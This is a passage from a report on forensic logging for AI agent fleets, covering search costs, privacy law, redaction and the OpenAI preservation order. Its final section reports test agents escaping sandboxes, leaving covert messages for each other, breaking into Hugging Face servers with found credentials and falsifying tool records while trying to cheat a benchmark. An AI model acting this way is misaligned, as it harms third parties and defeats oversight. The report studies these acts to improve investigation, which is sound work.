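Suppose a bank can spend one of DORA's four hours searching its logs, and its investigator needs to run 30 searches, with 90 seconds between them to read the results and plan the next one. That leaves 30 seconds for each search. If each took six minutes, like the options searches in the audit trail, the same investigation would take three hours and 45 minutes.

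### What a search has to read

Without an index, a search takes about as long as the store needs to read the data:

search time = compressed bytes read ÷ reading speed

We assume that the reference fleet's metadata compresses ten to one and that the machines storing it can together read 10 GB per second. We assume five to one for the new text in prompts and outputs, as in the cost estimates, because that text is less regular.

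| Data read | Compressed size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One column holding 5% of a day's metadata | 4.3 GB | 0.4 seconds |
| All metadata for a day | 86 GB | 9 seconds |
| The same column for a year | 1.6 TB | 2.6 minutes |
| All metadata for a year | 31.5 TB | 53 minutes |
| New text for 90 days | 25 TB | 41 minutes |
| New text for a year | 101 TB | 2.8 hours |

These times assume that nobody else is using the store and that its processors can decompress data as fast as the disks deliver it.

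Two measures reduce the search time from 53 minutes to 0.4 seconds. The first, partitioning by time (the filing by day described earlier), takes almost no extra storage. But events that arrive late, for example from a laptop that was offline, have to be added to partitions the store has already finished writing.

The second way to speed up searches is to store logs by column. A conventional database stores each record's fields together, so a search for a tool name also has to read the time, model and arguments. A column store keeps all the tool names together and reads only those. However, it writes efficiently only in large batches, and it has to read from every column to show one complete record.

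Columns also compress well because they store similar values next to each other. Luzzardi's *LLMs Are Good at SQL. We Gave Ours Terabytes of CI Logs* describes the log store of Mendral, whose AI agent diagnoses failures in automated software builds and tests. Mendral copies the details of a build, such as its author and the description of the code change, onto every log line. Before compression, the 48 columns take up eight times as much space as the log text alone, but they compress 35 to 1, to 154 GiB, about a quarter of the size of the uncompressed text. The change description compresses 301 to 1 because it's the same for thousands of lines in a row. The line numbers, which differ on every line, compress only 2.3 to 1.

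An agent fleet could copy the user, the agent version and the delegation onto every event in the same way. But the reference fleet's 10,000 agents write at the same time, so neighbouring events usually belong to different tasks. The store would have to sort each batch by trace ID to get long runs of identical values.

### Four kinds of query

#### Fetching one trace

An investigator may have a trace ID from a customer complaint but no date. Scanning a year of trace IDs takes 2.6 minutes, assuming that they make up 5% of the metadata. Bloom filters, the compact indexes that Mint uses to match traces, make this much faster. A filter for each block of data never misses an ID that is present, so the store can skip every block without a match. If p is the chance of a false match, the filter needs:

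bits per distinct ID = −ln(p) ÷ (ln 2)²

A filter with a 1% chance of matching by mistake needs 9.6 bits per trace ID. Suppose the fleet fills a block every 100 seconds with a million events that have 20,000 distinct trace IDs. Each filter then takes 24 KB, and the filters for a year take 7.6 GB, or 0.02% of the compressed metadata. The store reads them all in 0.8 seconds. About 3,150 of the year's 315,000 blocks match by mistake, and checking their trace IDs takes another 1.6 seconds. The whole search takes less than three seconds, plus the time to read the trace.

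#### Filtering recent events

Bloom filters hardly help with a question such as "Which refunds above $50 in the last 24 hours had no approval?", because almost every block contains refunds. The search has to read three or four columns of one day's logs, which takes one to two seconds if each column holds 5% of the data.

The filter has to be precise as well as fast. When Elastic searched for coding agents that had read password files, matching "credentials" anywhere in a file name also returned ordinary project files, so the company narrowed the pattern to the exact file name. Even then, agents routinely read files with connection settings, and the useful signal is a change in how often they do it. On a machine with about four such reads a day, Elastic would investigate 20 in an hour if the files were outside the agent's project.

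If people keep asking for the same counts, the store can calculate totals as events arrive. With ten tools, counting the fleet's calls by agent, tool and hour produces at most 2.4 million rows a day, compared with 864 million events. Calculating the totals adds a little work for every event, and people can use them only for questions that somebody anticipated.

#### Searching text across months

An investigator who finds a malicious sentence in one agent's prompt may want to know which other agents received it in the last 90 days. A full scan of the new text takes 41 minutes. An inverted index lists the events that contain each word, so the store can look up the rarest words in the sentence and read only the events that contain all of them.

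A word index takes up a lot of space. Suppose a word takes six bytes of text, half the words in an event are repeats, and each index entry takes 1.5 bytes. The fleet's 1.38 TB of new text a day then needs a 173 GB index, which adds 63% to the 276 GB of compressed text. The store also has to split every text into words before it can write the index. A word index is also poor at finding fragments, such as the last six digits of an account number.

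Mendral instead uses Bloom filters over short overlapping sequences of characters. These support searches for fragments of text and usually take much less space than a full index, but they can only rule out blocks. As a result, they speed up a search for a rare error message but make little difference when searching for a common word like "refund".

#### Following cause and effect across agents

A search that uses only parent IDs has to find everything that followed from an event one level at a time. It finds the event's children, then their children, and so on. Each level takes one scan of the parent ID column, which can't start until the previous scan finishes. For six levels of delegation, the search takes under three seconds if everything happened on one day, but 16 minutes if the handovers could have happened at any time in a year. If all the agents passed on the trace ID, one lookup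 finds the whole tree.

The stock market's audit trail shows what it can cost to add a shared ID after events are recorded. Each firm that handles an order reports it under its own identifier. Central software then links these identifiers and assigns a shared ID to every event in the order's history. According to the SEC notice, the computing for a provisional version costs $8,000 to $12,000 per trading day. The final version isn't ready until the fifth day after the trade, because firms need time to correct their reports.

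Reprocessing late records was the most expensive part, accounting for about 31% of computing costs from May to October 2025, though only 0.07% of events needed it. The exchanges asked to stop reprocessing completely. The SEC let them do less but kept quarterly relinking for trades from the last three years, because regulators would otherwise have to match records by hand, which the SEC considered difficult, slow and potentially inaccurate.

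Agent operators can avoid most of this work by passing the trace ID at each handover. To follow information that travels between tasks through an agent's memory, they also need to log the hash of each memory entry whenever an agent writes or reads it. An investigator could then trace the harmful action of the web agent that saved hidden instructions back to the manipulated page in a few lookups.

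### Latencies measured in use

Luzzardi reports the latency of 52,312 queries by Mendral's agent:

| Rows scanned | Queries | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 1,621 | 10 ms | 50 ms |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,608 | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 27,044 | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 8,515 | 40 ms | 390 ms |
| 1 to 10 million | 7,199 | 90 ms | 1.2 s |
| 10 to 100 million | 2,630 | 690 ms | 6.8 s |
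| 100 million to 1 billion | 1,814 | 6.8 s | 30.6 s |
| Over 1 billion | 1,029 | 31 s | 82 s |

Luzzardi summarises this as ten times the latency for ten times the rows. That fits the middle of the range, from about a million rows to a billion. Smaller queries spend most of their time on the fixed overhead of starting a search, so narrowing a search from 100,000 rows to 1,000 saves almost no time.

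The post doesn't specify the hardware, and the store is small compared with the reference fleet's logs. Its 154 GiB is about the size of two days of the fleet's compressed metadata and would fit in the memory of a single large server. At 21 bytes per line, it holds about 8 billion lines, as many rows as the fleet writes in nine days. The measurements are therefore good evidence that a column store can search a few days of agent logs in seconds, but they support only a rough extrapolation to a year of the fleet's logs. At 31 seconds per billion rows, scanning the year's 315 billion events would take 2.7 hours, about three times the 53-minute estimate.

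Query latency also excludes the time it takes for an event to become searchable. Mendral gets its logs through GitHub's API, which allows it 15,000 requests an hour. At first, its collector used up the allowance in bursts, had to wait for the next hour and fell more than 30 minutes behind. Mendral then spread the requests out to about three a second. It now aims to make 95% of events searchable within five minutes, and most take a few seconds. In the audit trail, a search can finish in four minutes, but the final links between events may not be available for days.

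### Restoring archived logs

Retrieving records from archive storage can add hours or days to a search. AWS restores most files from Glacier Flexible Retrieval in one to five minutes at its fastest setting, three to five hours at the standard setting and five to 12 hours at the cheapest. Glacier Deep Archive takes up to 12 hours, or up to 48 at the cheapest setting. Azure's archive tier can take up to 15 hours at standard priority. Google's Archive class, by contrast, returns data within milliseconds.

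A 12-hour restore is too slow for DORA's first report, and it can also threaten a 72-hour deadline if the investigation needs several restores in sequence. If logs from May point to an event in March, and those from March point to one in January, the three restores take 36 hours, not counting the time spent reading the logs. Restoring the whole period at once is safer.

Restored files may still have to be loaded into the log store before they can be searched. The store in the ten-minute burst example has spare capacity for only 5,000 events per second, so reloading one day of the fleet's metadata would take 48 hours. Operators can avoid reloading by archiving logs in a column format that a query program can read directly. They can also keep the Bloom filters in hot storage. The trace ID filters take up 7.6 GB a year, so they cost very little to store, and operators can use them to find which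 archived files could contain a given trace and need restoring.

From January to November 2025, only 750 of the 38,028 requests made through the audit trail's main search tool (2%) concerned trades more than three years old. According to the SEC notice, the figure excludes other ways of accessing the data. Rare use justifies keeping old records on slower storage, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant, since investigators may need them for the rare intrusion that stays hidden for a long time.

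Under the SEC order of March 2026, regulators have to ask a help desk to restore archived records, and query time limits apply only once the records are back in accessible storage. A company with its own latency target should decide whether the target includes restore time. If it doesn't, the company can meet the target even when an investigator waits two days for the records.

### AI agents as investigators

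AI agents are starting to search logs themselves, and they search differently from people. Mendral's agent made its 52,312 queries in 8,534 investigations, which works out to 6.1 per investigation, although Luzzardi gives an average of 4.4. The agent made more queries than regulators sent through the audit trail's main search tool in those eleven months. In one case, it traced an unreliable test to a software update from three weeks earlier. It ran about a dozen queries over hundreds of millions of log lines and finished in seconds.

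The agent usually starts by querying a compact table that has one row per build job, then searches the full log lines once it has a lead. Queries of the compact table made up 63% of its queries and had a median latency of 20 milliseconds. Searches of the full log lines had a median of 110 milliseconds, but one in 20 took more than 18 seconds. Operators of agent logs could do the same with a summary table that has one row per run.

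Mendral lets the agent write its own queries in SQL, the standard database language, because a fixed set of search functions would limit it to questions the developers had thought of. In an investigation, the important question is often one that nobody anticipated. But an agent can send several queries a second, and some will scan a lot of data. If ten agents each search one column of the reference fleet's daily metadata once a second, they need 43 GB per second from a store that can read only 10 GB per second. A single query that omits the date could keep the store busy for an hour. The audit trail's tool required a date or time range in every search, which is a sensible rule for AI investigators too. Operators can also limit how much data each agent may scan and reserve capacity for human investigators.

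Reading the results can take more effort than finding them. A thousand events with 1 KB of metadata each come to about 250,000 tokens, before counting any prompts and outputs. In a Hacker News discussion of Luzzardi's post, Mendral's co-founder said that the main agent has cheaper models read large amounts of log data and return only the relevant parts. This saves money and leaves room in the main agent's prompt, but if a cheaper model misses a relevant line, the main agent never receives it. The system should save each query with the IDs of the events it returned, so that a person can repeat the search and check what the models left out.

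Search tools can also cut off results before they reach a model. Elastic's query language returns at most 1,000 rows by default, and Elastic advises treating a result with exactly 1,000 rows as incomplete. An AI investigator that treats such a result as complete could report that an attack affected 1,000 files when the true number is far higher.

The transcript of a manipulated agent may also contain the text that manipulated it. An AI investigator that reads the transcript puts those instructions into its own prompt and could be manipulated too. The investigator should be allowed to read the logs but not to change them, send messages or use any credentials it finds there.

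## Privacy limits on what is logged and kept

Fast search also helps people who should not be reading the logs. Agent logs hold more personal material than most because they include whatever people typed in prompts and whatever the agent looked up, including details about people who never dealt with the agent. If a clinic's agent reads an email thread to book one appointment, the transcript can hold the names and illnesses of everyone in the thread. A logger that saves the full context at each step copies those details at every later step.

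Credentials end up in transcripts too. An agent that prints a configuration file while debugging may write a database password into the log, and anyone who can read the log can then open the database.

### What the GDPR asks of a log

Two GDPR principles limit logging. Data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation allows it to keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

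Neither principle sets a numerical limit, and possible future usefulness doesn't count as a purpose. This makes forensic logging difficult, because nobody knows in advance which records an investigator will need. The operator has to define a more specific purpose. If that purpose is to establish which agent made a payment and who approved it, the operator can justify logging the approver's name but not what the customer said about their divorce.

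Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless EU data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no retention periods of its own, so it probably limits what goes into the log more than how long the log is kept. An operator could therefore keep a minimal log for six months and delete transcripts sooner. This reading is plausible but not settled, and it fails if the transcript is the only record of something the log has to show.

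### The French regulator's periods

The most specific advice on periods comes from the French data protection authority, CNIL. CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) is a non-binding recommendation on application logs:

| Situation | Recommended period |
|---|---|
| General case | 6 months to 1 year |
| Internal checks where misuse would seriously harm people | More than 1 year, usually 3 at most |
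| Legal duty, litigation or analysis after an attack | Longer, with documented reasons |
| The underlying data has a retention period under 6 months | No personal data from it in the log, or automatic purging |

An operator can't justify a longer period just by pointing to the limitation period for prosecuting misuse.

A one-year log, at the upper end of the general range, would reach back to the start of 94% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data, so that limit would hinder investigators little. CNIL's advice on content is a bigger obstacle, because CNIL recommends that each entry identify the person who acted, the time, the type of operation and a reference to the data concerned, without copying the data itself. A transcript consists largely of such copies. They can also remain after the original is gone, for example when a company deletes a customer's file but the agent's log still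 contains passages from it.

CNIL wrote this for people using applications, before agents were common. Its newer guidance on filtering employees' web traffic isn't about agents either, but a gateway between agents and tools raises a similar problem because it can read everything that passes through. According to the legal news site Mondaq, CNIL recommends keeping the content of requests only if the filter detects something malicious, and leaving banking, health care and public service sites encrypted. Under the same rule, a company running agents would keep a transcript only when a detector flags the run, and would lose the transcript of every harmful run the detector misses.

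Data protection rules can also require logs. Swiss rules reproduced by the country's data protection authority, EDÖB, require organisations to keep logs of personal data processing for at least one year. Organisations must store these logs apart from the system they describe and may use them only for data protection checks or security.

### A record of someone's working day

Agent logs contain data about the employees who use the agents. A developer's prompts show what they don't understand, which drafts they abandoned and when they took breaks. Elastic leaves prompts out of its logs, but this removes only some of that information. Its collector still records about 200 timestamped events per machine per day with the user's email address, enough to chart someone's working hours.

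CNIL warns that logs can reveal employees' professional behaviour, and recommends collecting such data in proportion to the sensitivity of the system and the harm its misuse could do. Employers can therefore justify logging the users of an agent that reads patient files more closely than the users of one that formats slides. They must tell users that they are being logged, what data is collected and how long it is kept. Using the logs for anything other than security may breach the purpose limit, so a manager would struggle to justify ranking developers by their agent logs. In Germany, a works council also has a say before an employer introduces a system that can monitor staff.

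### Technical measures and what they cost an investigator

| Measure | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|
| Recording metadata only | The content that explains why the agent acted |
| Redaction before writing | The masked values, permanently, and some harmless text masked by mistake |
| Reversible codes for names | Time to look people up; links between systems that use different codes |
| Encryption by field | Text search across the encrypted fields |
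| Restricted and logged access | Time, when the approver is asleep |
| Shorter retention for content | The reasons behind anything discovered late |

Redaction has to run before an event is first written to disk. If the collector redacts events only after reading them from a buffer on disk, the original text is still on the agent's machine. Redacting even later is worse, because it changes records that a hash chain already covers.

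Reversible codes keep more evidence. The software replaces "Maria Lind" with "P-4471" everywhere and stores the list of names elsewhere. An investigator can follow P-4471 through a year of events and needs the list only to learn the person's name. But the data is still personal as long as the list exists, and a phrase such as "the only nurse on the night shift" can still identify someone.

Encrypted text doesn't compress, so the software has to compress each field before encrypting it, and short fields compress poorly on their own. In the worst case, the reference fleet would lose the entire five-to-one compression saving on content, and keeping a year of content in cold storage would cost about $24,000 instead of $4,800. That is affordable, but losing text search is a bigger problem, because finding a malicious sentence would require decrypting everything first.

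Access controls are the privacy measure that hinders investigators least, because they leave the evidence intact. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a system in which, by default, none of the company's staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read those that automated systems flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. But the sensitive text still exists, so an intruder could steal it or a court could demand it.

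#### How much automatic redaction misses

Redaction error rates depend heavily on the kind of text. Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on hospital notes, and it found about 99% of the identifiers in similar notes. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark*, tested Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, Presidio, on European court judgments. With default settings, Presidio found roughly 70% of the passages that could identify someone and less than half of the direct identifiers. A model trained on such judgments found more than 90%.

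The 99% figure is probably too high for agent logs because they mix emails, program code and database output. Even at 99%, a transcript with 50 identifiers has only a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of having them all caught, if the misses are independent. If each of the reference fleet's steps contained one identifier, about 1.7 million identifiers a day would be missed.

Newer models may do better, but the fleet produces about 346 billion tokens of new text a day. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, having a model read it all would cost about $35,000 a day. One day of reading would cost more than a year of cold storage for the same text.

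### One refund before and after redaction

Suppose the refund agent sends money to a bank account that the customer names:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T14:03:22.418Z",
  "trace_id": "t-51c8",
  "tool": "payment.refund",
  "requested_by": "Maria Lind, maria.lind@example.com",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "7719",
    "amount_usd": 60,
    "account": "EX41 5500 0127 9036",
    "note": "Maria Lind wants the money sent to her sister's account"
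  }
}
```

After redaction, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T14:03:22.418Z",
  "trace_id": "t-51c8",
  "tool": "payment.refund",
  "requested_by": "[NAME], [EMAIL]",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "7719",
    "amount_usd": 60,
    "account": "[ACCOUNT]",
    "note": "[NAME] wants the money sent to her sister's account"
  }
}
```

Masking the name barely hinders the investigator, who can still find the customer by looking up the order number in the shop's database. Because that lookup is possible, the redacted record is still personal data.

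Masking the account number makes fraud much harder to investigate. Suppose someone has talked the agent into 40 refunds, each for a different customer and with a different story about a relative. An investigator would want to know whether all the money went to one account, and could find out with a single query of the original log. In the redacted log, the same word replaces the account number in all 40 records and in those of thousands of legitimate refunds. The investigator has to ask the payment service, which may not have kept the destinations.

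Replacing an account number with a consistent code such as "ACC-82f1" instead of "[ACCOUNT]" lets an investigator see which log entries involve the same account without revealing the number. Operators should therefore use codes for values that an investigator might need to compare, such as accounts, email addresses and devices, and mask only values that nobody needs to compare, such as passwords and card security codes.

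### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

The GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased, for instance when the organisation no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for legal duties to keep records and legal claims. If none applies, the operator has to erase the data, even though the log is designed to prevent that. Deleting a record breaks the hash chain, and write-once storage blocks the deletion altogether.

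Operators can avoid the conflict by keeping personal content in an ordinary store and putting only its hash into the protected log. They can then delete the content without touching the chain. If the content itself has to be in the protected log, they can make it unreadable by destroying an encryption key, a method known as crypto-shredding:

1. The software creates a random key for each person and keeps it in a separate key store.
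2. Before it writes an event, it encrypts the fields about that person with their key.
3. It computes the hash chain over the encrypted record.
4. An authorised investigator who needs the fields requests the key, and the key store logs the request.
5. When the person asks for erasure, the operator checks for a legal hold or a duty to keep the record.
6. If there is none, the operator destroys the key and every backup of it.

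Destroying a key makes the fields encrypted with it unreadable but changes no bytes in the log, so the chain still passes its check. A million 32-byte keys fit in 32 MB. With a separate key for each person and month, the operator could also enforce a retention period on write-once files by destroying old keys on schedule.

Deleting an encryption key doesn't erase decrypted copies of the text, which may remain in search indexes, exported query results and the transcripts of AI investigators. Events about several people are harder to erase, because one sentence in a transcript may concern both a customer and their sister when only one of them has asked for erasure. If the software fails to recognise a name in free text, it won't encrypt that name with the right key, so crypto-shredding is subject to the same detection errors as redaction.

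#### Is what remains still personal data?

Lawyers disagree about whether encrypted log data is still personal once its key has been destroyed. Under the GDPR, data is personal if someone can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Nobody can do that with a modern cipher and no key, so operators argue that the data is effectively anonymous. The US standards agency's guidelines on wiping storage media support them on the technical point by accepting key destruction as a method. Others argue that nobody can prove every copy of the key is gone, and that a cipher may weaken over the decades a log survives. CNIL's 2018 guidance on blockchains treated making data inaccessible in this way as coming close to the effects of erasure, without equating the two.

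In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for every organisation that holds it. That depends on whether the organisation can reasonably identify the people in the data. The ruling helps operators somewhat, but it concerned a recipient that never had the key, not a company that says it has destroyed its own.

How well a hash protects personal data depends on whether someone can guess the input. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a fast graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so a plain hash of a phone number hardly protects it. Investigators use the same kind of guessing to match a logged hash to an email, as in the case of the stolen AWS key, but anyone else who has the emails can do it too. The remedy is to add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and to delete that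 value along with the content. After that, nobody can test a guess, including the investigators.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also require a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and want ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied until further notice, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

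OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team. It also covered OpenAI's API, which many companies build agents on. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API logs within 30 days. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a zero-retention agreement.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the order conflicted with its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations, and that the deleted chats could add little to the tens of billions it had kept. In a later filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), it objected that the court had no evidence to justify such a sweeping order.

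In January, Judge Wang refused to order wholesale preservation and asked OpenAI whether it could segregate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers suggested in a new letter that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

When Judge Wang refused reconsideration on 16 May, she questioned whether deleted chats resemble the ones that remain. She had earlier given the example of a user who uses ChatGPT to get past the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes everything. Her objection is a good one. If 10 in 10,000 chats reproduce articles, and users delete half of those but only 5% of the others, a sample of the surviving chats would put the rate at about 5 in 10,000, however many billions survive. She left the question of proportionality open for a hearing and invited proposals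 for a narrower order.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order (MediaPost, 2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) dates the ruling to 26 June. The parties then agreed to end the general preservation duty as of 26 September, after four and a half months (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

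In its October update, OpenAI described the remaining data as a limited set from April to September 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team can access. In July 2026, the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse the company of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them.

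An agent operator could have started with an arrangement like the final one. If each record includes an account, a region and a date, the operator can propose a narrow hold to a court before the court imposes a broad one. The software also needs a way to stop scheduled deletion, including key destruction, for selected records only.

### Zero retention and the fight over who keeps the prompts

Such an order can't apply to data that a provider never stored. TechRepublic describes organisations scrambling to get zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses. The programmer Simon Willison expected some paying API customers to leave for providers whose retention promises the order didn't undermine.

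Safety monitoring is a reason to keep data longer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention agreements. The company says some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

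OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting.

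Anthropic then moved in the same direction with a system, announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Banks and other regulated companies had told Anthropic that they couldn't easily let another company hold the data, and that any human reviewers had to be their own staff. The system reached public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Its alerts contain no prompts or responses. They can flag an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

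The name "zero retention" is slightly misleading, because the customer still stores the prompts, pays for the storage and has to answer any erasure request or court order. This helps investigators inside the company, who have the transcripts at hand, but puts outside investigators at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy could expose a falsified agent log, but that check is much weaker when the company under suspicion controls both copies.

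Some companies want more control than either system offers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports growing interest in open models. A company can run these models itself, so no provider has a copy of its data.

### Fuller records or fewer

Advocates of fuller records argue that the records protect the people an agent's actions affect. Surapani and colleagues hold that every consequential action should be traceable to a person and open to challenge. A rejected job applicant can't contest a ranking if the employer has deleted the inputs. CNIL accepts part of this argument, since it regards logging as a safeguard for the people whose data is in a database and allows longer retention where staff might misuse that data.

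CNIL recommends an upper limit because a large log attracts attacks and tempts its owner to use it for something else. The OpenAI order is another reason to keep fewer records, because it turned data that people had deleted into evidence in a dispute they had no part in, and no access policy would have prevented that.

The argument for fewer records is much stronger for content than for metadata. A record that agent pay-7f21 issued refund r-90417 with the approval of employee-112 exposes little, and an auditor may need it years later. The complaint that led to the refund exposes more, and it is usually less useful as evidence once the deadline for disputing the refund has passed. If an agent was manipulated, however, the evidence is in the content, and months may pass before anyone looks for it. Keeping content for 30 days is more than enough for an agent that answers questions about opening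 hours. For agents that can move money or change permissions, encrypting the content and keeping it for about as long as the metadata is easier to defend than deleting it after 30 days.

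## What the logs showed after the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Both companies and a team of outside investigators then had to work out from logs what hundreds of agents had done and why.

### The intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through a given flaw. OpenAI ran them in closed environments (sandboxes) without internet access and supplied them with software through an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in the package store, and they used flaws in it to get onto the internet.

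In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found the agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how this scorer worked.

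On 10 July the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. It covers roughly 17,600 actions, with 7,677 on the busiest day and 1,130 on the quietest, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on the duration. The recorded activity lasted four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days of that time.

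That averages 0.045 actions per second, with 0.09 on the busiest day. The reference fleet takes under two seconds to log as many events as there were actions in the whole attack. If the fleet's traffic had contained this attack, about one event in 220,000 would have belonged to it. At 1 KB each, all the actions would fit in 18 MB, so recognising them was harder than storing them. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion from several related signals together.

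At least part of this log must have come from a machine outside Hugging Face, because the count starts on 9 July with the escape from the sandbox, two days before the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. That machine was probably the rented cloud sandbox that the agents had taken over as a staging ground. Other victims can't count on having such logs, because a careful intruder would delete them. The log is probably also incomplete, since it averages about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, which seems few for agents that worked for hours.

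Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

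The log didn't show whose agents these were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this discovery is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in its response to the intrusion.

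Matching credentials connected the two companies' evidence, just as a refund number connects an agent's trace to the payment service's log. The match would have been impossible if either company had masked every credential. A hash of each access token would have been enough for the match, and such tokens are too long and random for anyone to work out from the hash by guessing.

### The evidence OpenAI provided

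OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. It also gave them 1.2 million message-board entries from a store of about 20 million files and folders. Most of the entries were fragments of about 5,900 files that agents had split up to share, and the investigators could decode about three quarters of those files. They estimate from a sample that less than 5% of the store's other entries came from ordinary use. Simply counting unusual entries might therefore have exposed the misuse early.

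OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A second search, for any transcript that mentioned the message board's location, found nearly all the agents involved. A search for a resource that all the attackers used can find the parts of an attack that investigators don't yet understand, which a search for known signs tends to miss.

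The investigators proposed a broader search on 3 August, and OpenAI replied that it would need substantial additional time. They received the new transcripts on 15 August and only then discovered that agents had falsified some of the records. A report based on the first set of transcripts would have missed this.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They found both the agent and the action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. They conclude that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant message-board activity, though with a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. They could check this only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

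### Gaps that better fields would have closed

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times in between. Many of these clock readings existed only because agents had got onto the internet without permission.

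In about 139,000 test cases, the median error in the estimated times was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. The worst was about nine hours off. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is because known times tend to cluster together. The estimates weren't accurate enough to settle some questions. For example, three agents seem to have falsified tool records before another agent announced a method to the whole board, but the investigators couldn't rule out an error in their times.

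A time field would have prevented this problem. It takes about eight bytes, or 0.8% of a 1 KB event. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investigators asked, so at least some of the information existed outside the transcripts.

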